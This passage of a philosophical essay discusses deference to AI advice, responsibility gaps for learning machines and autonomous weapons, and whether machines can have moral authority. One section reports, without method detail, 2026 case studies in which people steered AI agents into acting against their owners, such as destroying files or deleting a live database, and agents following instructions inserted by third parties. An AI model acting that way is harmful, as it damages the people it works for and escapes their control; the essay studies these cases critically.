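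*Epistemic Deference to AI* nevertheless argues against replacing one's own reasoning with an AI system's verdict. An expert may have overlooked something that a layperson knows, and users may be especially likely to assume that a successful AI system has already considered everything. People who let a system shape what they see and believe may also become unable to notice its errors, because it does not show the hesitation or inconsistency that can reveal when a human expert is wrong. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for a verdict without reasons may be left with no grounds for her decision that she understands. These last two worries apply less to systems that can express doubt and explain their answers, although an explanation helps only if it reflects what produced the answer.

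The paper prefers what it calls a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
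- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The telephone call from the confused patient is an example of the last.

The two approaches lead to the same choice when the nurse has no special information about a pair of patients and knows only the two track records. The odds are 4 to 1 that she is right and 19 to 1 that the program is. When they disagree, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the program's choice, so she should accept it every time, just as she would if its answer replaced hers. Weighing the two judgements also gives her a better idea of how confident to be. When she and the program agree, they are right 76 times in 77, but when they disagree the program is right only 19 times in 23, so a disagreement is a good reason to look again.

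A nurse who weighs the machine's judgment against her own should override it only when she has unusually good grounds. If she is right 99 times in 100 when she feels this sure, the odds are about five to one in her favour and she should override. But she needs to know how reliable her confidence is, because a nurse who feels 99 per cent sure and is right only four times in five will override far too often.

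Himma reaches a similar position out of concern for autonomy. He argues that if people can get the benefits of an expert's directives by giving them great weight, they should do that and keep the freedom to act on their own assessment. He mentions cancer patients who check their doctors' advice against recent research, and who should probably still accept the advice in most cases where the two conflict. But he makes an exception for people who know they are not competent to second-guess the expert, since leaving themselves free to do so may lead to a disastrous mistake. He says it is an empirical question how many people are in that position.

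Quigley's alternative for the law is a habit of obedience, in which people comply automatically and deliberate only when something stands out as wrong. The habit leads to some mistakes, but it saves time and protects people against their own biases. The nurse could follow the program in the same way, stopping to think when a patient telephones or a recommendation looks bizarre. This is close to the default deference in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, and it is probably a more realistic description of what a busy nurse could do than either complete replacement or a fresh weighing of every case.

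The choice affects what kind of adviser the program can be. If its answers replace hers, it only needs to give her a name. She still has the right to decide, but she no longer weighs its view in each case, and that weighing is part of what makes something advice. She uses her own judgement only when she chooses the program and reviews its record, and she may gradually lose the skill she needs to review it.

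She can weigh the program's answers only if it helps her tell its four errors from its 19 successes. It should show how certain its answer is, whether the case is unlike those on which it was tested, and which facts it used, since otherwise she cannot know whether the telephone call is new information. She also has to stay skilled enough to use what it shows her. *Epistemic Deference to AI* counts this as an advantage of having her weigh the answers, since experts who must look out for errors are less likely to lose their expertise. The paper presents this arrangement as a case for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. That case holds only while the human corrects more decisions than she spoils, which becomes harder as programs improve. Objections about standing, such as Darwall's and Adams's, do not weaken as programs improve.

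The nursing agency faces the same choice when it writes its rules. If it orders the nurses to follow every recommendation, it gives up the chance of reaching 96 and turns the advice into an instruction from their employer. If it lets them override the program freely, the result may be closer to 87.5. It could reasonably ask them to record any information they had that the program lacked. A patient who waited too long could then ask the nurse to explain her decision, whether she overrode a program with a better record than hers or followed it despite his telephone call.

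## Must whoever decides be able to answer for it?

If the nursing agency let the program assign visits by itself, a patient who waited too long would have no nurse to question, and it would make little sense for him to blame the program. Many people think this is the real objection to letting machines decide moral questions. The argument is short:

1. Whoever makes a moral decision must be someone whom others can hold responsible for it.
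2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
3. Therefore machines do not make moral decisions.

This would supply the link missing from Stephan's argument, between having the right to decide and being able to answer for the decision. He relies on something like it in two cases. In his MercatorNet essay, the police come for a care-home robot's operators, owners and programmers because the robot is only their tool. In the case of credit scoring, banks automated much of their lending and were still hit by the housing crash of 2007, and Stephan holds responsible the people who believed in the computer forecasts and the complex computerised investments.

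The credit case fits his argument well, because bankers chose how far to trust their computers and could have chosen otherwise. The care home case is less straightforward. The police might come for the programmers, but the programmers may not be to blame if they tested the robot carefully, warned the buyers about its faults and could not have foreseen what it did that night.

### The responsibility gap

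In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) named this difficulty. On his account, holding someone responsible means expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or responding to her with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had control, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. Control of an ordinary machine passes from maker to user with the operating manual, because the user then knows how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

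Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross and steers accordingly. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the vehicle was steering by data it gathered after landing. In a more everyday case, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make some errors, so the delay need not be a defect in the product. The manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a warning, but Matthias treats that as a separate complaint.

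He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to fairly be held responsible for them. Society can either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft made the decision.

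The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander took a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence but don't determine what it does. People could hold the aircraft itself responsible only if they could punish it, and he argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong machine.

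Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. An army could decide to hold the commander responsible, at the risk of punishing her unfairly. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) finds a similar problem in law. Superiors are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Commanders of fully autonomous weapons would usually escape liability under that test.

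Most philosophers agree with Sparrow that machines cannot be full moral agents. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) describe this as a near consensus and infer from it that machines cannot give testimony either. Philosophers hold the view for different reasons. Deborah Johnson says that computers have no intentions arising from freedom, while Joanna Bryson says that responsibility for a robot should work as it does for any other tool.

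The gap gives Stephan a good reason not to hand moral decisions to machines, since there may be nobody to blame when they go wrong. But it also means he can't assume that some owner or programmer will always be responsible. And it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that machines do not make moral decisions, because Sparrow's problem arises only if the aircraft chose to bomb the soldiers. If it made no choice, it was a more complicated version of an artillery shell, and the officer who launched it is responsible in the usual way. Stephan's argument can show that people should not let machines make such decisions, but not that machines never make them. Matthias's problem is harder to avoid by calling the machine a tool, since nobody foresaw or controlled what the lift did, whether or not it "decided" anything.

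### Deciding without answering

People often separate making a decision from answering for it. A seven-year-old who throws a stone through a neighbour's window has decided to throw it, but nobody holds her fully responsible. Her parents may have to pay for the glass, and the neighbour may fairly ask why they weren't watching her, though they did not decide to throw it. Sparrow's complaint about child soldiers is that adults leave life-and-death decisions to someone who cannot be responsible for them. This complaint makes sense only if children can make those decisions.

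The law often requires an employer to compensate people whom an employee injures at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a van driver runs a red light and injures someone while working, the employer may have to pay for the harm, but the driver is still to blame for the decision. In many legal systems, a defendant cannot sue a judge over a verdict, however bad it is. But the judge usually still has to give reasons, a higher court can overturn her ruling, and the public can condemn her for it, so she can be held responsible in other ways.

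The child is therefore the real counterexample, since a child can make a decision without being answerable for it. Answerability is more plausibly a requirement for being trusted with a decision, though even that has exceptions. A court might reasonably let a fourteen-year-old choose which parent to live with, knowing that her choice will badly hurt the other. The adults would then have to answer for letting her choose, and perhaps for how they prepared her, but they would not have to make the choice themselves.

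### Companies and machines

Companies are another hard case, because people hold them responsible although they are not human beings. When a chemicals company poisons a river, its neighbours blame the company, even if they don't think any one employee is responsible for all the harm. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether people could hold machines responsible on the same grounds.

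Courtenage sets three conditions for responsibility: controlling one's actions, intending them, and knowing what harm will follow. A company can meet them through its procedures for comparing options, its plans and its policies about harm. An intelligent machine also appears to meet them, since it can rank possible actions, represent a goal and apply a definition of harm. Carissa Véliz and others object that responsibility requires sentience, but Courtenage replies that companies can be responsible without being sentient. He also thinks Sparrow's view of punishment is too narrow, since people boycott companies even though a company can't experience a boycott.

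Courtenage argues that machines are not responsible for what they do because someone designed them. He imagines that X wants Z to suffer and secretly limits Y to different ways of hurting Z. Y may still be responsible, because he may want to hurt Z. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible, even though he acts on his own desires and feels free. Courtenage argues that a machine is always in this second position, because its designers chose both its goal and how it makes decisions.

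Companies also have designs, such as charters and articles of association, but they consist of people, who bring in beliefs and desires from outside the design. A board may adopt environmental goals that the founders never considered, because its members care about rivers. A machine has users and supervisors, but they are not parts of it. Its choices still come from its design if it chooses partly at random, because its designers made it do so, or if it rewrites its own code, because it judges the changes by the standards they gave it. Courtenage concedes that a robot whose only instructions were to make people happy, and to learn how, might have so loose a design that it could be responsible for what it did.

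That exception could be large. Courtenage assumes that designers control what a machine wants, whereas Matthias worries that they cannot predict what it will do. Both can be true of the lift, which always pursues short waiting times but finds its own ways to achieve them. But when a system picks up much of what it pursues from examples, it is hard to say who manipulated it into wanting what. Parents and teachers also give children desires the children did not choose, and Courtenage accepts that people can be responsible despite much influence of this kind. He admits that he cannot say how much would make them no longer responsible.

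His view also has the strange consequence that a firm that replaced its directors and staff one by one with software would gradually stop being capable of responsibility, though its customers might notice no difference. That may be right, but if so, companies are answerable only because there are people in them, which is close to what Austin says about authority.

The comparison with manipulation also weakens the premise that whoever decides must be answerable. When X manipulates Y into hurting Z, Y chooses how to do it but isn't responsible for it. If machines are like Y, they make decisions that somebody else should answer for. In the example that person is obviously X, but an engineer who meant no harm and took every precaution is not much like X.

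### Whether the gap is real

Some philosophers think Matthias and Sparrow require too much control for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car when it hits him, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it could kill a civilian, even if he doesn't know when it will. Johannes Himmelreich also argues that commanders have enough control over such weapons to be responsible for the harm the weapons do.

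This reply is convincing for weapons, since everyone knows roughly what can go wrong with them. It is weaker for machines that do many kinds of work, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The epileptic driver raises a further difficulty, because people blame her for taking a bad risk by driving. A hospital that installs a well-tested robot, knowing that it injures fewer patients than the staff did, has taken a good risk. If the robot then injures someone, it is not obvious what to blame the hospital for.

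Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) rejects the idea that machines create a responsibility gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarizes the argument as follows. Either people can trace responsibility to a human, so there is no gap, or there is no suitable person to blame, so it is a mistake to demand one. The second answer is reasonable when the harm comes from an earthquake. But if a hospital buys a machine to make decisions that a doctor used to answer for, its patients can object to the purchase precisely because it leaves them with nobody to blame.

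*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage for a different reason. It argues that AI systems of the kind it considers can't bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. That doesn't follow, because even if a machine's share is nil, the human shares may not add up to full responsibility for what happened. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute delay, and loses it in a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for that loss, even though the vehicle in this version makes no decisions.

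Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to an older disagreement about the place of attitudes such as resentment in responsibility. Much depends on whether people want someone to resent or someone to explain what happened, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, separates the two. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener proposes that anyone who causes a harm of a type they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, even if they were not at fault.

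On this view, too many people are answerable for AI accidents, rather than too few. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol's software makes a car speed up when its sensors misread a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and so do the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed.

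Kiener gives the victims many people to question, but they may still not learn why the decision was made, which is what they most want to know. The lorry driver can explain everything he did. If a triage program passes over a patient who then dies, its engineers can explain how they trained and tested it, and the hospital can explain why it bought it, but perhaps no one can say why this patient came second. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know both who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were.

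### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could close the gap by writing a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. She would need no other causal connection with its actions. She would accept the risk of blame in return for holding a prestigious office, much as ministers sometimes resign over failures they knew nothing about.

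Her consent deals with part of Sparrow's worry about treating commanders unfairly. It can make her liable to resign or pay, but it probably cannot make her guilty. A man who agrees to take the blame for his brother's theft does not become a thief. A duty to answer for what happened seems easier to take on than guilt. Kiener (2025) explores whether taking responsibility could be a normative power, like promising. If it is, a hospital director could bind herself to explain what the triage program did, apologise to the family and put things right, without pretending that she had done wrong.

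Champagne and Tonkens are right to ask for someone of high standing, because organisations can be tempted to choose someone junior. Danaher cites Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for users of automated driving systems, who may take the blame for accidents even though they had no say in how the systems work. An agency could shift blame onto its most junior nurse in the same way, by having that nurse sign off every recommendation.

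### Choices nobody should have to answer for

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves some wrong behind, such as choosing which patients get ventilators when there are too few. People may persuade themselves that nothing was lost, pass the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person often just moves the distress, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that nobody else has to. A present-day machine would feel no distress, but Danaher thinks people get the full benefit of handing it the choice only if they also stop looking for a human to blame.

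He limits this to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns against delegating so much that people lose the ability to make moral choices themselves. But he rejects the premise that whoever decides must be answerable, because he thinks something that can't answer for its decisions is occasionally the better decision-maker.

Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce responsibility for it, so hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not have made it themselves without blame. He adds that nobody should blame people for tragic choices anyway. But then a doctor who allocates the ventilators herself deserves no blame either, and it would be fairer to stop blaming her than to replace her. Danaher's best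 answer is that people keep blaming doctors, and doctors keep blaming themselves, and that using machines might change this.

A bigger problem is that managers have an interest in describing ordinary cuts as tragic. Rubel and colleagues, whom Danaher discusses, use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility by handing a decision to something else. They give the example of Facebook, whose automated system had facilitated antisemitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened. Somebody therefore has to answer for the claim that a choice really was tragic, and for the selection of the machine. Danaher's argument can excuse the managers from blame for which patient died, but it doesn't excuse them from answering for that claim or that selection.

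### Agents and weapons in 2026

Matthias's examples mostly involve one machine with an identifiable maker and user. Much of the 2026 writing is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and may interact with other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which people could steer agents into acting against their owners, for instance by destroying files. It concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and leaves open whether it should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may depart from its user's instructions because of errors, misalignment or instructions inserted by a third party, and that the law cannot hold the agent itself responsible.

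Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, attribute part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that gives itself moral law. If an agent deletes a company's live database, saying that it acted autonomously seems to explain the deletion while drawing attention away from whoever set the agent's permissions and authorised its use. This supports Stephan, since human decisions led to the deletion. But Medsker and Virmani also say that no individual fully controls what such agents do, that the agents act faster than people can intervene, and that existing law does not fit them. They note that the European Union has withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive.

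Many of these failures look more like negligence than like Matthias's responsibility gap. Someone who lets an agent delete a live database that has no backup has made an ordinary, blameworthy mistake. Legislators could also decide who pays for the damage before philosophers agree about blame. The remaining cases are accidents that happen even though everyone took reasonable care, and agents that act on each other's outputs will probably make them more common.

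The military debate has not settled the matter either. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that the moral burden stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. But he adds that a commander may also do wrong by refusing to use AI that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians. This seriously challenges Sparrow's proposed ban, which would preserve responsibility for deaths but might lead to more of them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller expects autonomous weapons to be exceptionally accurate. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that armed forces are mainly combining people with AI, so contrasting human soldiers with autonomous weapons is misleading. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), complains that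 the debate has narrowed to legal compliance. For her, responsibility means answering to the people whom force affects and treating them as humans rather than datapoints.

### Answering for the outcome or making each decision

Stephan wants to conclude that humans must make moral decisions, but concern for answerability more directly supports a weaker requirement, that some human must answer for what happens. This allows a machine to decide particular cases, provided that someone has agreed to answer for it, knows how it tends to go wrong and can stop it.

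Requiring a human to approve each decision does not guarantee that someone can answer for it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if he fires on a wrongly marked aircraft, it is unclear how responsible he is for the death. Human approval can also defeat the purpose of a machine. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would make someone answerable for it, but patients in those places would get no diagnosis.

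The stronger requirement needs a further reason. Sparrow suggests one when he says that we owe it even to enemies that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. If a person is entitled to have another human being consider his case before he is killed or imprisoned, then having someone answer for the decision afterwards will not be enough. That entitlement is plausible when life or liberty is at stake, but hardly plausible when a nurse is choosing which of two patients with sore knees to visit first. It also depends on a human being bringing something to the decision that a machine would not, and the possibility of blame doesn't explain what that is.

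Stephan's care-home robot lies somewhere between these cases. Before it starts work, the home could at least name someone to meet the family of anyone the robot hurts, and give that person the power to switch it off.

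## Are moral decisions tied to the person who faces them?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, tries to identify what a human brings to a moral decision that a machine would not. He argues that a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that an engineering problem does not, and that moral advice gets its weight from the person who gives it. Both ideas come from his former teacher, the philosopher Raimond Gaita, and Sparrow admits he is not sure how much he has added beyond applying them to AI.

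Unlike Stephan, Sparrow doubts that a machine could do much more for someone with a moral problem than a book could.

### Adam, Brian and Charles

Sparrow compares three people who rely on outside help.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he often favoured his family. He left no instructions, and Adam is his only child. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam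 types in the details, does what the app suggests and sleeps well, confident that he did the right thing.

Brian wants to know how much it would cost to pay off a mortgage, but he struggles with compound interest. An accountant friend recommends an app, and he plans his loan around its answer. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. He takes it to a garage that a friend has always found reliable and does what the engineer suggests without further thought.

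Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles would be foolish to ignore this advice. If it turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly on the information they had. Adam can't take the same comfort, because if he comes to believe that the app was wrong, he will feel remorse for his own decision. His thinking was also too shallow. That criticism would make no sense for Brian, because there is no shallow or deep way to work out compound interest.

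Sparrow denies that the difference arises because ethics is just a matter of opinion. If ethics were just opinion, Adam could not get the answer wrong and would have nothing to agonise over. Sparrow also denies that legal responsibility explains the difference, since Brian is legally responsible for his loan. If the loan could ruin Brian's children, he would face a moral question too. Sparrow would then say that anyone could do the sums, but that whether to expose the children to the risk was Brian's own problem.

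But the three cases differ in other ways. People can check the mortgage app's answers, and Charles's friend has used the garage for years. Adam's app has only been shown to agree with ethicists, so he may be foolish simply because he has no evidence that they are right. His sleeping so well also counts against him.

If Adam had instead telephoned a wise and kind uncle, done what he said and given it no more thought, he would still seem shallow. This supports Sparrow's claim that moral problems differ from sums, but it also suggests that Adam's mistake was to stop thinking, a mistake he could have made with any adviser, human or machine.

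### Why Adam cannot pass it on

Sparrow's first thesis is that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who cannot hand the decision or the remorse to anyone else.

In *Good and Evil*, Gaita (2004) describes a climber who needs to find the safest route off a mountain and decide whether to leave his injured companion to fend for himself. If he can't work out the route, or has lost his nerve, he can give that problem to his partner, who may be better at it. He can also ask for and take advice about his companion, but he can't hand that decision over. Gaita then imagines someone who tells a professor of ethics on Friday evening that he has a moral decision to make by Monday but will be busy all weekend, and asks for a solution first thing on Monday morning. Gaita thinks this request is absurd for the same reason that there are no Nobel laureates in morality.

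He admits that this is puzzling, since each of us also has to make our own decisions about tax, yet we can let an accountant do the preparatory thinking. Part of his explanation comes from the philosopher Peter Winch, who wrote about Captain Vere in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Vere decides to hang a sailor whom he considers innocent before God. Winch said that he could not have done it, although he and Vere would have described the case in the same terms. He concluded that two people in the same situation can make opposite decisions and both be right, because each finds out, in deciding, what is morally possible for him.

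If Winch is right, nobody could have worked out Vere's answer for him. But Billy could fairly complain that his life should not depend on which captain he happened to sail under. Sparrow is more cautious. He denies that two people with Adam's dilemma could choose differently and be equally right, though he thinks a person's response to a dilemma can change what is at stake in it. Sparrow's view is easier to believe, but it makes Gaita's puzzle harder to solve. If there is a right answer for anyone in Adam's position, it is not obvious why someone else couldn't find it.

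The argument from remorse is stronger. Gaita tells of a Dutchwoman who was sheltering three Jews while she took part in a plot to kill Hitler. She ordered them to leave because their discovery would have forced the plotters to give up. All three were murdered within days. She later said that she hated Hitler most of all for making a murderess of her. She had not killed them, and she had a serious reason for sending them away, but neither fact let her think of their deaths as someone else's doing. *Minstrel Shows and Murderous Tautologies* (Backström, 2026) explains that, for Gaita, remorse concerns the victim, and describing it as distress at having broken one's own principles is a parody. If a wise friend had advised the Dutchwoman to send the three away, she might have come to hate the friend as well, but she would still have been the one who sent them.

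This shows that nobody can take over what another person has already done, but someone can sometimes take over a decision before it is made. If Adam had a sister, he could tell her that he couldn't bear to choose and ask her to do it. The decision would then be hers, and so would most of the remorse, though he might be ashamed of having left it to her. Families do this, and it isn't always cowardly. She could take his place because Zack is her father too, which suggests that the problem belongs to whoever has the right relationship to Zack, not to Adam alone.

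An app has no such relationship. Sparrow also thinks that a machine's choices can never be decisions *for the machine*, because he cannot imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. On this view, Adam has made the decision himself by an odd method, as if he had opened a Bible at random and obeyed the first verse he saw, and has not passed it to anyone.

Sparrow concludes that the designers and users of AI face all the moral dilemmas it raises, and that one or the other becomes responsible for whatever it does. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

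### Having something to say

Sparrow's second thesis is that moral words get their weight from the life and demeanour of the person who says them. He calls this weight moral authority, and does not use the phrase to mean a right to decide. He says the same sentence can be profound when a morally exemplary person says it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. He also points out that the main principles of ethics would fit on a short handout, but nobody becomes good by reading one.

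Sparrow does not think all advice works like this. Adam might ask the doctors a factual question, such as what his father's life would be like if he survived. It also would not matter who explained to Adam how utilitarians calculate expected benefits. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar decision, and what she says cannot be separated from how she says it.

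Gaita makes the same point with the example of a jaded adviser. We can still trust a scientist who is bored with his subject, provided he has a good memory and has not been bored for so long that he has fallen behind. But we would not take a moral problem to someone we knew to be morally jaded. Gaita imagines a deeply bitter man asking for advice from someone who is too weary to respond to him properly. The adviser has thought hard about such matters before and may even have published an article on them, but it would be grotesque to give the man the article. Gaita thinks the weariness leaves the adviser with nothing to say, while many philosophers would say it merely makes good advice harder to accept.

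Much of Raimond Gaita's work draws on the example of a nun. *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love* (Cordner, 2025) quotes his account of working as a student in a psychiatric hospital, on a ward of patients whom the staff thought incurable and whose families had stopped visiting. A few devoted psychiatrists spoke sincerely of the patients' inalienable dignity. One day a nun came to the ward. The way she spoke to the patients, her facial expressions and the way she moved made Gaita realise that he and the psychiatrists had been condescending. She showed him that the psychiatrists didn't believe in their hearts what they said about the patients, although she had put forward no view that they would have rejected.

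Gaita knows that an impressive manner can mislead. He contrasts Socrates with the orator Gorgias, and says that charisma gives words no more weight than shouting does. He sensibly advises listeners to rid themselves of sentimentality and naivety, but this is hard to do when a confident fraud has a kind face. Prejudice can mislead listeners too. Gaita describes racists who see black people's faces as unable to express anything deep, so that their grief seems to be only "grief" in inverted commas. Backström objects that racists do see the depth and refuse to admit it. Whichever is right, people with a great deal to say have gone unheard because of how others saw their faces. Someone may have moral authority, in the sense of deserving to be heard, even if her audience can't see it.

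Sparrow argues that machines have no moral authority. They have not led lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and they lack the expressive faces and bodies that help people tell wisdom from glibness. He says that if people could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one, neither word applies to machines. He thinks a machine could give advice only as a book does, for example by explaining the structure of a problem.

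Gaita had already argued that machines cannot really converse. He asked what it could mean to tell a machine, "for pity's sake think about what you have just said". People now say this kind of thing to chatbots all the time, and the chatbots apologise and often produce a better answer. The request is therefore no longer as pointless as he made it sound, though he could reply, and may well be right, that a chatbot has no life of its own to speak from and is not ashamed of its first answer.

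### A letter, a memoir and a voice on the telephone

Much moral advice reaches people without a face attached, so it is worth asking how much of the second thesis depends on faces.

Suppose Adam receives an unsigned letter. The writer says she once told doctors to stop treating her mother, and that for years afterwards she thought less about whether she had been right than about having decided so quickly that she had no time to say goodbye. She suggests that he spend an evening at the hospital before he acts. Adam can't see her or check her story, but it would be reasonable for him to take the letter seriously. If he then learns that a program wrote it and that there was no mother, the suggestion is still as good as it was, but the letter loses some of its value because he had taken it as a report of what it is like to live with such a decision.

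A human hoaxer's invented story would have had the same effect. The letter therefore supports Sparrow's claim that a person's life can give weight to their words, but that weight depends on the life being real, not on Adam seeing the writer's face. A program could have made the suggestion honestly if it had never claimed to have had a mother.

A dead author's memoir is even further from conversation, because the author can no longer answer questions, reconsider or feel remorse. Gaita nevertheless relies on Primo Levi's account of a night in Auschwitz when a fellow prisoner got out of bed to clean a desperately ill boy, and lifted him "with the tenderness of a mother". Gaita takes this as evidence of what goodness is, though he knows the prisoner only through Levi's words. Gaita's own readers likewise know the nun only through his account. Cordner never says he met her, but he finds the account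 powerful and illuminating.

When Sparrow compares machines to books, he must therefore have textbooks in mind, because a memoir can do much more than set out the structure of a problem. A program could show Adam a passage from Levi, and the passage's weight would still come from Levi. If the program instead blended a thousand memoirs into one paragraph, nobody would have lived the life that the paragraph seemed to describe. The paragraph might still help Adam as a summary of what people in his position tend to regret, but he should read it as he would a survey.

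A helpline caller knows nothing about the adviser's past. Suppose a woman rings to ask whether she should tell her brother that his wife is having an affair. The volunteer who answers may be twenty-two and have no experience of anything similar. But the caller can hear whether the volunteer is listening, from the pauses and from whether each question follows from what she has just said. A tired volunteer who read the same questions from a card would be a good example of Gaita's jaded adviser. In this case the volunteer's words carry weight because the volunteer is paying attention, and their life history hardly matters.

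A program with a good voice could pause in the right places and ask apt questions. If the caller later found out that it was a program, she might feel cheated, because she had thought that someone was staying up to listen to her. She might also decide that the questions had helped, which Sparrow can explain less well than her feeling cheated.

Sparrow treats life history and demeanour as parts of one thing, but the letter and the memoir carry weight even though readers cannot see the writer's demeanour, and so do the words of a volunteer whose history the listener does not know. His remark about bodies and faces adds less than he thinks. If machines lack moral authority, it is mainly because they have not lived through anything and, as far as anyone can tell, do not care about the person they are talking to.

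### A machine that knows Adam well

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) accepts that ethics is complex and personal, and that it would be naive to assume machines can be moral. But she thinks Sparrow's intuition about Adam depends on how he tells the story.

In her version, an AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices, including his reactions to moral questions. Adam is distraught about his father and can't decide, and time is running out. He thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He realises that he is the person who knew his father best, and that Hal knows him best. So he consults Hal, aware that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin expects readers not to blame this Adam, and most of them probably won't.

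Sparrow could answer that Gogoshin has changed Adam more than she has changed the machine. Her Adam agonises, understands that the responsibility is his and looks for help because he takes the decision seriously. Gogoshin herself says that the responsibility stays with him, so her example fits Sparrow's first thesis quite well. Predicting what Adam would choose is also different from advising him what he should choose. If Adam has always put his own comfort first, Hal will predict a comfortable choice. The same problem arises with Zack, since a program trained on his behaviour would have recommended favouring the family, and one trained on his books the opposite.

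Gogoshin sees part of this difficulty. She says a good adviser should share the values of the person who consults it, but should also point out considerations he has missed or given too little weight. She doubts that an adviser needs moral standing to do this. Someone might read a message on a tea towel without knowing who put it there, think it over and decide to live by it. Sparrow would probably say that the reader has done all the thinking, and that any scrap of writing can start a person thinking. But a machine can do more than a tea towel or a book, because it can respond to what Adam says. It could point out that he has mentioned the three patients five times and hasn't once said what his father would want. A remark like that could change his decision, and a machine can make it without having lived a life.

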